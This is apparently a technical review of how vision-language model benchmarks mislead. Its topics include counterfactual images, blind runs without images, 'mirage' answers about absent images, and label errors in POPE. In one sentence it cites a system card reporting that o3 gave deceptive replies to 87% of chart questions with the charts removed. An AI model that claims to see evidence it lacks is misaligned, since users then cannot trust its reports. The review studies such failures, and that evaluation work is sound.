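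The models' age is another possible explanation. CounterCount used Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, both from 2026, while FREAK's models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make better use of the image while they reason. The two papers' reasoning experiments have no models in common, so their results can't separate the effect of model age from that of the different tasks.

CounterCount's own gain is also less certain than it looks. The 3.8-point rise amounts to about 21 more correct answers per model on the 554 edited pictures, and each model was run only once. The runs without reasoning always took the most probable token and stopped at 128 tokens, while the runs with reasoning allowed 16,384 tokens and used sampling, at temperatures of 0.6 or 1.0. Some of the change could therefore come from sampling. Accuracy also rose by 4.6 points when the models had to supply the number themselves, so chance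 alone is unlikely to explain the average gain, but the results for single models could change in another run.

The rise and fall in VLMBias needs a different explanation, because Vo and colleagues took a subset of the questions and sorted the answers by how many tokens Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini used, rather than setting the amount of reasoning themselves. A model may use more tokens on harder pictures, so accuracy could fall with length even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

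Suppose a model uses 500 reasoning tokens on each of 100 easy pictures and gets 60 right, then uses 3,000 on each of 100 hard ones and gets 20 right. A graph would show accuracy falling from 60% to 20% as reasoning gets longer, but the difficulty of the pictures could explain the drop, and shortening the reasoning on the hard ones might lower their score further. Differences between pictures could also explain the rising part of the curve. For example, o3 used no reasoning tokens in 36.1% of cases, and these may have been the pictures for which it most readily produced the usual answer.

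Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to "overthinking", but their data show only a correlation. To test whether overthinking causes the fall, researchers would have to run the same pictures at several fixed reasoning budgets. CounterCount and FREAK did compare the same questions with less and more reasoning, so differences in difficulty can't explain why those two tests disagree.

In VLMBias, the models gave fewer usual answers at the longest lengths, but also fewer correct ones, so they must have made more errors of other kinds.

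### PriVE-Bench: reminding the model of the usual fact

Sun and colleagues released PriVE-Bench in July 2026, along with an extension, PriVE-Tools, which gives models a closer view of the altered detail. The main test has 1,469 counterfactual images in five subject areas. For the medical images, the team took brain scans made with one MRI setting and replaced the tumour with the same tumour from a scan made with a different setting. The model has to notice the mismatch, which doesn't require a diagnosis.

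The prompt includes a reminder of the usual fact before each question. With reasoning off or at the lowest level available, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the edited ones. These averages weight the five areas equally, but results varied widely from one area to another.

| Area | GPT-5 on originals | GPT-5 on edited images | Usual answers on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
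| Missing parts of objects | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fashion logos and patterns | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Features of common objects | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
| MRI scans | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Average | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 78 points in counting but rose by 12.5 points for common objects. A test with the same five areas but more counting questions could show a far larger overall fall for the same model.

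The reminder matches an ordinary picture and contradicts an edited one, so it probably widens the gap between the two scores. Because all the published results use the reminder, they can't show how much of the 31.6-point fall comes from the picture and how much from the prompt. Running the same images with a neutral question would separate the two effects.

Sun and colleagues also showed models the original and edited images together. This raised accuracy for seven of the eight models, with GPT-5 gaining 7.8 points. Averaged over all eight, accuracy on counting questions rose by 12.1 points, though no model got more than 35.9% of them right. Average accuracy on missing parts fell by 17.4 points, and InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 31.0% to 1.2%. Seeing the complete object may have strengthened the model's bias towards answering that the part was there.

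### Crops and zooms made in advance

A tester can also give the model a closer view of the altered part. In PriVE-Tools, a crop enlarges the relevant region and cuts out much of the rest, while a zoom panel keeps the whole picture and adds an enlarged detail. Neither has labels or arrows that might reveal the answer. The question and scoring stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the added view.

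| Model | Change with crop | Change with zoom panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 points | +4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.6 | −0.7 |

Both closed models improved, while five of the six open ones got worse with either view. With only two closed models, it is unclear whether size, training or something else made the difference. GPT-4o-mini judged the closed models' answers, and Qwen3-8B judged the open models' answers. This matters less for these changes than for a comparison of raw scores, because the same judge graded each model's answers with and without the closer view.

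The crop lowered InternVL3.5-38B's share of usual answers by 2.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy, because unclear and other unclassifiable answers rose by 8.5 points. Reporting only the bias rate would have made the crop look helpful.

The effect also depended on the subject. Across all eight models, crops raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points, and zoom panels raised accuracy on MRI scans by 5.3 points. On counting, even the better of the two views lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

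This last result challenges Vo and colleagues' inference from their background experiment that models would count much better if they could crop accurately. Sun and colleagues supplied accurate crops, and counting didn't improve on average. Differences between the experiments could explain this. A crop can still show enough of an animal to identify it, and the prompt in PriVE-Tools had already reminded the model of the usual number.

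The team made the crops from regions it already knew to be altered. A chatbot working alone would have to detect a possible alteration and locate it before cropping the image. PriVE-Tools therefore measures only whether a model can use a good crop it is given.

### Models that choose their own tools

Vo and colleagues tested that second ability by giving o4-mini tools to crop, zoom and run Python code on the image. Its accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%, and it used the tools on only 29.66% of the questions. If the whole gain came from those questions, accuracy on them rose by about 6.4 percentage points. The researchers attribute the low use to the model's overconfidence in answers such as a dog having four legs, which leaves it no reason to zoom in.

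When o4-mini used tools, its accuracy kept rising with the time it spent, whereas accuracy in reasoning without tools eventually fell. The model chose when to use tools and for how long, so this too is a correlation. Without tools, o4-mini scored 23.18% in this experiment and 20.25% in the main one. That gap is larger than the difference tools made, so a model's name isn't enough to identify a result.

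FREAK tests DeepEyes, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to "think with images". It scored 28.39%, the lowest of any model in the main results. The results don't list tools as a setting, so the score is weak evidence about whether inspecting an image helps.

Training a model to mark what it counts may work better than offering it optional tools. Vo and colleagues found that models trained explicitly to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% on VLMBias, about twice the mean of the five commercial models. Because Moondream points to each item it counts, it can't easily answer without locating anything. But these are different models, and their training may have improved their counting in other ways.

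To measure the effect of tools in a newer model, a tester should run every question with the tools on and again with them off, and record each time the model uses one. A third run that supplies the correct crop of the image would help explain the failures. A model that succeeds only in the third run can use a closer view, but either doesn't crop the image itself or crops the wrong part. If it fails in all three, better cropping is unlikely to help.

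## Checking whether the questions can be answered without the image

The question "What color is the green tiger in the image?" can be answered without the image. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) give it in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* as an example of the faulty questions a language model wrote for their test, which people then had to correct or remove. Most questions that give away their answers are harder to spot by reading. To find them, a tester can do a blind run, which means repeating the test without the images and counting how many answers are still right.

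### Two ways to run a test blind

The tester can remove the image without telling the model and leave the prompt unchanged, or can tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 both ways on three benchmarks. In the first version, the prompt still included the instruction to answer "based on the microscopy image" or its equivalent. The second version added a statement that the image had been removed and a request for a best guess with a reason.

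GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess without the image than when the image was removed without notice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, it scored lower when told to guess in 23 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model responding as if an image is there draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it reasons cautiously from the text. They didn't examine the model's internals, and the request for a reason may also have changed its answers. A tester who uses only the guessing version may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

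Standard training does little to teach a model to detect a missing image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves that ignoring images raises a model's training loss by exactly the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose 99 of every 100 training pictures of dogs show four legs and one shows three. Ignoring the picture then adds only 0.08 bits to the loss per question about legs, compared with 1 bit for a yes/no question whose answers are evenly split. The training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so nothing penalises a model for answering as if a typical picture were there.

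Ahmed and colleagues also ran each question with an all-black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. They then trained models to decline in all three cases. This reduced the share of replies that treated the invalid image as real evidence from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's scan. The training also made models decline some valid images, and the share declined ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

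Testers should count refusals separately when they run the questions without the image. Most scoring programs mark a reply such as "I can't see an image" as wrong, so a low score may come from refusals rather than from questions that require the image.

### How often models describe images that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes an absent image without expressing any doubt. They sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image. GPT-5 judged the replies, and the mirage rate is the share that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The rate averaged above 60% across the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For example, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted "ninety-eight" people in a crowd.

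*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models. But the rate depends on training and on the prompt. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting when it couldn't complete a task, including when an image was missing. On a set of chart questions with the charts removed, 9% of its replies were deceptive, compared with 87% for the older o3 (OpenAI, *GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). In Asadi and colleagues' test, adding a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models.

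### The mirage score

The mirage rate counts how often a model fails to notice that the image is missing. The mirage score measures how much of its accuracy remains without the image:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. With images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it keeps without images, is 43.8 / 61.5 = 71%. Four leading models had average mirage scores of 70% to 80% across six benchmarks. Averaged across the models, the scores for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99% and were generally highest on the medical ones.

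Chance accounts for part of these scores. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so guessing gets about 20% right. If we subtract 20 points from both accuracies, GPT-5.1's score falls to 23.8 / 41.5 = 57%. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 50 / 70 = 71%, even though the questions contain no clues to the answers.

Models also vary more than the averages show. The team's published counts for three models on three of the benchmarks give mirage scores from 47% to 75%, with Gemini 3 Pro lowest on all three. The prompts also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on the two benchmarks where the team tested the effect.

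A high mirage score shows that the test can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that answers based on what it expects. It doesn't prove that the model ignores images when it has them.

### B-Clean: deleting what models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison without images, removing them silently.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
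3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, and delete whatever it can answer too.
4. Run the models with images on the remaining questions.

They applied it without the optional step. The table gives accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
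| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean deletes good questions along with bad ones, because a model can be right by luck. If three models guessed independently and at random on a test with five options per question and no flawed questions, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. The share of questions it deletes is therefore a poor measure of how many were flawed.

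B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its blind answer will be wrong again. This filtering, not the images, probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing.

Asadi and colleagues stress that the scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning. They also report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The evidence for this is weak because the final gaps were about five and ten questions, respectively.

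A fairer check compares the cleaning with random deletion, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, a test about videos of rooms. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting as many questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the filters had targeted questions the model could answer without the video. The same comparison for B-Clean would need a new run without images, because the cleaning removed every question answered correctly in the first one.

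### Hiding only the object

Models can't reliably answer the questions in POPE, the yes/no test about objects in photographs, without the image. With no image, six of the seven models that Lan and colleagues tested in May 2026 scored 50% or 51%, and Gemma-3-12B scored 57%. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so these scores are close to chance, and the models do use the photographs when they have them.

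The models don't seem to need much of each image, though, since two of them lost only about three points when the team deleted 75% of the visual tokens. Those tokens come from the end of the image encoder, so each may already carry information about other parts of the picture. The team therefore also edited the photographs. For questions about an object that was present, they covered or replaced that object.

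| Change to the photograph | Share of "yes" answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 93% to 99% |
| Black over the object's exact outline | 67% to 94% |
| Black box over the object and its immediate surroundings | 44% to 84% |
| A different object in its place | 27% to 63% |

In the second row, "yes" is sometimes reasonable because a black shape can still reveal what the object is. In the last row, "yes" is wrong unless the edit failed or the photo contains another object of the same kind. The rest of the scene probably suggested many of these answers. For example, a baseball player makes a glove likely.

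A blind run can't detect this habit, because it removes the scene along with the object. Counterfactual tests have the same problem. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't mention a dog, so the model can apply what it knows about dogs only after it recognises one in the image. A better check would cover the dog's legs and leave the rest of the picture visible. If the model still answers "four", the number came from its prior knowledge of dogs.

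Lan and colleagues also looked for changes that the answers don't reveal. They computed the decision margin, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%, the margin Δ is ln(95/5), or about 2.9. If covering the object changes these to 60% and 40%, Δ falls to about 0.4. The answer is "yes" both times, so accuracy stays the same even though the model favors "yes" much less strongly. In the experiment, margins fell when the team covered or replaced the object, but they generally stayed well above the near-zero margins measured with no image.

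An "unknown" option should let a model express this kind of doubt, but no model chose it more than 9% of the time, even with 75% of the picture blacked out.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it was ignoring an image it had received. The researchers labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label in two open models. On matched pairs of questions, probes that read the model's main internal signal were right 57% to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 97% when the probes could compare the activity with and without the image, but the labels came from comparing the model's answers in those same two runs.

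The team suggests that mirages occur either because the model answers from the text alone or because it forms something like a false image internally. They present this as a hypothesis, since the evidence is only correlational. It is also uncertain whether a given answer is a mirage, because a model often gives the same answer whether it looks at the image or assumes what it shows.

### Why the same habit raises one score and lowers another

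Answering from a prior inflates the score on ordinary photographs, where the prior is usually right, and lowers it on counterfactual images, which are designed to make the prior wrong. Lin and colleagues found this pattern when they replaced the images in their test with noise. Eight models still averaged more than 95% on questions about ordinary scenes but did much worse on questions about strange ones, such as a burning ice cube. The two sets asked different kinds of question, which may explain part of the gap.

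A simple mixture shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model looks properly at a share p of the pictures and gets those right. For the rest it answers from its prior, which is right for a share a of ordinary pictures and never right for counterfactual ones. Then:

- Ordinary score = p + (1 − p) × a
- Counterfactual score = p

With p = 20% and a = 87.5%, the same model scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 90% on the ordinary test and 20% on the counterfactual one.

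| Share of pictures the model looks at | Ordinary score | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (blind run) | 87.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 90% | 20% |
| 50% | 93.75% | 50% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 80% |

A model that uses 80% of the pictures instead of 20% scores 60 points higher on the counterfactual test but only 7.5 points higher on the ordinary one. Two models with similar scores on an ordinary test can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on the image.

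Real models also make mistakes when they answer from the image. If q is their accuracy on those answers, the counterfactual score becomes p × q, and so does the first term of the ordinary score. When the prior is always right on ordinary pictures (a = 100%), the ordinary score is higher than the counterfactual score by 1 − p, the share of answers that come from the prior.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on real medical images, 100 of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, such as a hand with six fingers or two kidneys fused into one. The models averaged 71% accuracy on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. Three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%.

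| Model | Typical | Rare | Usual answer on rare images | Implied p | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 64% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% | 35% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 93% | 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 10 points higher than GPT-5 on typical anatomy and 19 points lower on rare anatomy. Under the mixture model, the two are about equally accurate when they use the image, but GPT-5 uses it nearly twice as often. These estimates are rough because each score comes from only 100 images.

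The mixture fails for Gemma 3 4B. It implies that only 7% of this model's answers come from its prior, yet the model gave the usual answer to 41.2% of the rare images. The mixture probably fails because it assumes that the prior is always right on typical images. A model that guessed at random would score the same on both sets, and the formula would wrongly put its reliance on the prior at 0%. A small gap between ordinary and counterfactual scores is reassuring only if both scores are high.

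The mixture also assumes that a model uses the image either fully or not at all, whereas decision margins show that a model can use some of the visual evidence without changing its answer. But, as the mixture predicts, the gap between typical and rare images reversed when Mayer and colleagues reversed the language prior to favour the rare anatomy.

Letting models answer "Unsure" didn't help much here either. Leading models did so for 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the rare ones.

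### Patterns in the answers and leaked test items

A blind run shows which questions a model can already answer without images, but not which ones it could learn to answer from patterns in the test. To measure what a model could learn, Brown and colleagues divide a test's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four parts with the correct answers, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has been used for testing.

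Such training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7% to 42.7%, partly because more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". It hardly changed the score on MMMU, the benchmark that MMMU-Pro revises. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, which suggests that it used general knowledge rather than patterns in the test.

A model can get a high score on an image benchmark using only patterns in the text. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model they started from predates the benchmark by about nine months, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

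Counterfactual tests can have such patterns too. About 75% of the altered animals that Vo and colleagues used have five legs, so a program that always answered "five" would score about 75% without seeing any picture, far above the commercial models. The counting model Moondream-2B scored 74.36%, almost the same as that program would, so its score alone doesn't prove that it counted. Test builders can avoid the problem by removing legs as well as adding them, and by mixing in unaltered animals.

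Leaked test items cause a different problem, because a model that saw them in training can remember individual answers. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a finding by the developers of the language model LLaMA-2 that more than 16% of the questions in MMLU, a text-only knowledge test, overlapped with training data. It also cites experiments in which even a small leak inflated scores, especially for larger models. In the mixture above, if the model with p = 20% had memorised the answers to a fifth of the counterfactual pictures, its score would rise from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% with no improvement in its vision.

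Developers can search their training data for test items, but they have to decide what counts as a match. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes a training example only if both its image and its text closely match a test item. It requires both because many datasets reuse the same photos with different questions, and a stock question may appear with thousands of pictures. The filter can't remove what the language model memorised from text before its training on images began.

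A blind run can reveal a leak if the wording of a question identifies the item, but not if every picture comes with the same question about legs, because the model would have to recognise the picture to recall the answer. For such tests, the best check is to make new pictures by the same method and keep them private. If a model does much better on the published pictures than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably seen the published ones.

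## Checking the labels, the repeatability and the agreement with people

The answer key can be wrong even when a question depends entirely on its picture. POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, and the people who labelled COCO overlooked some objects and misnamed others. Even with a perfect key, a score means little if it changes when someone rewords the questions, or if the scoring program marks the answers differently from people who read them.

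### Relabelling POPE's photographs

Neuhaus and Hein made RePOPE, a corrected version of the test, by having two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous. Most of the errors were in questions originally labelled "yes".

| Original answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same questions in all three sets) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
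| "No", random set | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular set | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial set | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all three sets | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve lookalikes or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involve things that are easy to miss, such as chairs behind a tennis player or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. For example, COCO's labellers didn't agree on whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

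Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. The table shows six of them, with F1 (which combines precision and recall) averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Yes-rate, original labels | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
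| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7th) | 89.8% (16th) |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 88.8% (11th) | 88.2% (17th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The models that fell in the ranking had answered "yes" to more than half of the questions, and those that rose had answered "yes" less often. On the original labels, only 4.4 F1 points separated first place from last, so modest changes could move a model many places.

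The original key favoured frequent "yes" answers because about 140 of its 1,500 "yes" questions asked about objects that weren't there. A model that hallucinated one of these objects was marked right, while a model that correctly said "no" was marked wrong. Wrong "no" labels had the opposite effect, but each set had only about 26 on average.

Correcting the labels helped InternVL2.5-78B more than InternVL2.5-26B. The larger model seemed to miss 254 objects under the original labels but missed only 78 under the corrected ones, which raised its recall from 83.1% to 93.4%. The smaller model had less to gain because it started with only 98 apparent misses, which fell to 12. Their rates of false "yes" answers about absent objects hardly changed, at about 4% for the larger model and about 14% for the smaller one. Comparing the models on that rate instead of F1 would therefore have favored the larger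 one even under the original labels.

The correction also changed the balance of the test, since "yes" is now the right answer to only 43% of the remaining questions. A model that answers "yes" to half the questions on RePOPE is therefore doing so slightly too often, and accuracy now gives more weight to questions about absent objects.

After the answer key was corrected, the number of false "yes" answers on the random set nearly doubled for most models. For Ovis2-8B, it rose from 22 to 45. About half of these errors had been missed because the original key also wrongly listed the objects as present.

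A later audit also found many faulty labels in POPE. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* used Claude Opus 5.5 to re-examine questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the answer key, along with a random sample of others. The audit estimated that nearly 10% of POPE questions had a wrong or ambiguous label, compared with about 15% in RePOPE. A person who checked eight of the flagged POPE questions agreed with Claude on all eight.

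### Label errors matter more as models improve

When a model makes few real errors, mistakes in the answer key can account for most of the errors counted against it. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers from a single view of the image when it judges further inspection unnecessary. On POPE, 234 of these quick answers counted as wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of them were right and another 41 concerned ambiguous questions, leaving 56 clear errors.

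*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that tests derived from ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's rate of label errors. Selecting images that models get wrong can concentrate these errors, as the earlier example with 20 mislabelled images showed.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the effect on a test selected in this way. The score of the best of 103 image-recognition models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the scorers accepted corrected labels as well as the original ones. About half of its apparent errors were on images for which the original key had no correct answer. But this scoring still gave credit for matching a wrong label, which a fair correction would also remove. Without that credit, the model gained only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images concerned, because 13% of the answers previously marked correct no longer counted.

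Some newer tests come with their own audits. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 200 items from PVFH-Bench, the test with loaded questions about absent objects, and found that 95.3% of the "present" labels and 99.1% of the "absent" labels were valid. As in POPE, the "present" labels were wrong more often.

### Four checks borrowed from psychology

Psychologists ask whether a questionnaire gives the same result when repeated (reliability) and whether it measures what it claims to measure (validity). Yan and colleagues applied both ideas to hallucination tests, using 20 versions of nine open models. Three of their four checks use the Pearson correlation between two lists of model scores, S and T:

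r(S, T) = Cov(S, T) / (σ_S × σ_T)

Here Cov is the covariance of the two lists and σ is the standard deviation of each. A value of 1 means that the scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The four checks are:

- Repeat runs (test-retest reliability): r between the scores from two runs with different random seeds.
- Equivalent questions (parallel-forms reliability): r between the scores on the original test and on a reworded version.
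- Correct items (content validity): the number of valid items divided by the number of items checked. A valid item has a clear question and a correct answer.
- Agreement with human grading (criterion validity): r between the automatic scores and the scores people give after reading the same replies.

| Test | Repeat runs | Equivalent questions | Correct items | Agreement with human grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
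| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 84% | 0.9634 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 90% | 0.9321 |
| AMBER, descriptions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 74% | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 76% | 0.6818 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 79% | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 88% | 0.7938 |

POPE's near-perfect correlation between runs is unsurprising, because changing the random seed has little effect on one-word answers and a program marks them the same way each time. But the program also uses the same faulty labels each time. Yan and colleagues judged 16% of the POPE questions they sampled to be invalid, close to the share that Neuhaus and Hein found wrong or ambiguous. MMHal-Bench and GAVIE are less repeatable because a judge model grades the replies, and its grades vary.

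Scores can change between runs even when the correlation is high. If every model lost 20 points in the second run, r would still be 1. Answers can also be unstable in ways that total scores don't show. Yin and colleagues asked each of FREAK's multiple-choice questions in six different option orders. GPT-4.1 and InternVL3-78B had almost the same average accuracy, 43.78% and 43.63%, but GPT-4.1 was right in all six orders on only 31.5% of the questions, compared with 35.9% for InternVL3-78B.

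### Do negated questions measure answer bias or language skill?

For the yes/no tests, Yan and colleagues made the "equivalent" version by negating each question, so that the right answer reversed. "Is there a chair in the image?" might become "Is there no chair in the image?" They attribute the low correlations to models that favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Two models show how the scores changed on POPE:

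| Model | Accuracy, original | Yes-rate, original | Accuracy, negated | Yes-rate, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 66.1% | 75.9% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.1% |

Otter fits their explanation, since it said "yes" to most questions both times. Qwen-VL-7B fits it less well. It could tell present objects from absent ones in the original test but answered "no" to almost every negated question, and a constant preference for "no" wouldn't explain that change.

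Difficulty with negation is another possible cause. Suppose a model gets 80% on the original questions. If it handles the negated versions equally well, it will get 80% again. If it ignores the word "no" and answers as before, it will get 20%, even though it identifies what is in the pictures just as well. Some negated questions are also ambiguous, because "no" in reply to "Is there no chair?" can mean either that there is no chair or that there is one.

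Negation is hard for models even when the answer options aren't "yes" and "no". *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) negated 7,379 two-choice questions, for example by changing "Who wrote this book?" to "Who did not write this book?" Accuracy fell by 29.7 points on average across 20 VLMs, and the best model fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. Smaller models often answered as if the "not" were missing.

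*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared simple rewording with a reversal of meaning. When the researchers rephrased a question about an object's colour, three VLMs gave the same result in 93.9% of cases. When they asked which of two things was smaller instead of larger, agreement fell to 48–54%, about chance level. POPE's low correlation therefore probably reflects both answer bias and weak handling of negation, in unknown proportions.

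The correlation of 0.36 is also imprecise. With 20 models, its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.10 to 0.69, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the 20 are versions of the same model. Most of the 20 date from about 2023, and newer models may have different biases. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of text-only questions, found that newer language models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

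Yan and colleagues also compare these results with those for their own test, HQH, which uses free-form answers and a judge model. HQH's correlations were 0.998 between repeat runs, 0.986 between equivalent questions and 0.956 with human grading. But HQH had an easier check than POPE, because they reworded its questions with synonyms and didn't reverse their meaning. A fair comparison would use synonyms for both tests and report negation separately.

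Newer studies have repeated the check on other tests by rewording questions without reversing their meaning. In *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), paraphrased questions raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by 3% and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 11%, though Qwen stayed ahead. *PSF-Med* (2026) rephrased questions about medical images in clinically equivalent ways. GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%. These rates come from the 500 questions on which models changed their answers most often, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

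### How a reworded prompt changed the length of captions

For descriptions, Yan and colleagues changed the prompt from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image." A person would treat these as the same request, but some models wrote far less in response to the second. The table gives the results on AMBER's images. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture.

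| Model | CHAIR, first prompt | Words | CHAIR, second prompt | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.085 | 81 | 0.031 | 11 |
| Otter | 0.102 | 47 | 0.128 | 63 |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 0.109 | 56 | 0.044 | 23 |
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 0.151 | 105 | 0.037 | 10 |

The last model's CHAIR score fell by three quarters when its average answer shrank from 105 words to 10. This moved it from worst of the four models to second best. Otter, the only model whose answers got longer, dropped from second best to worst. The pattern was the same on OpenCHAIR, which covers more kinds of object, and the last model's share of false objects fell from 52.5% to 26.1% with shorter answers.

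Only the length of the captions had changed, not the models' ability to see the images. Testers comparing captioning models should therefore fix or report caption length and try more than one prompt wording.

### Agreement with human grading

In psychology, reliability limits validity, because random error in a score weakens its correlation with everything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40. Its scores could correlate with an outcome at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63, even if researchers measured that outcome perfectly.

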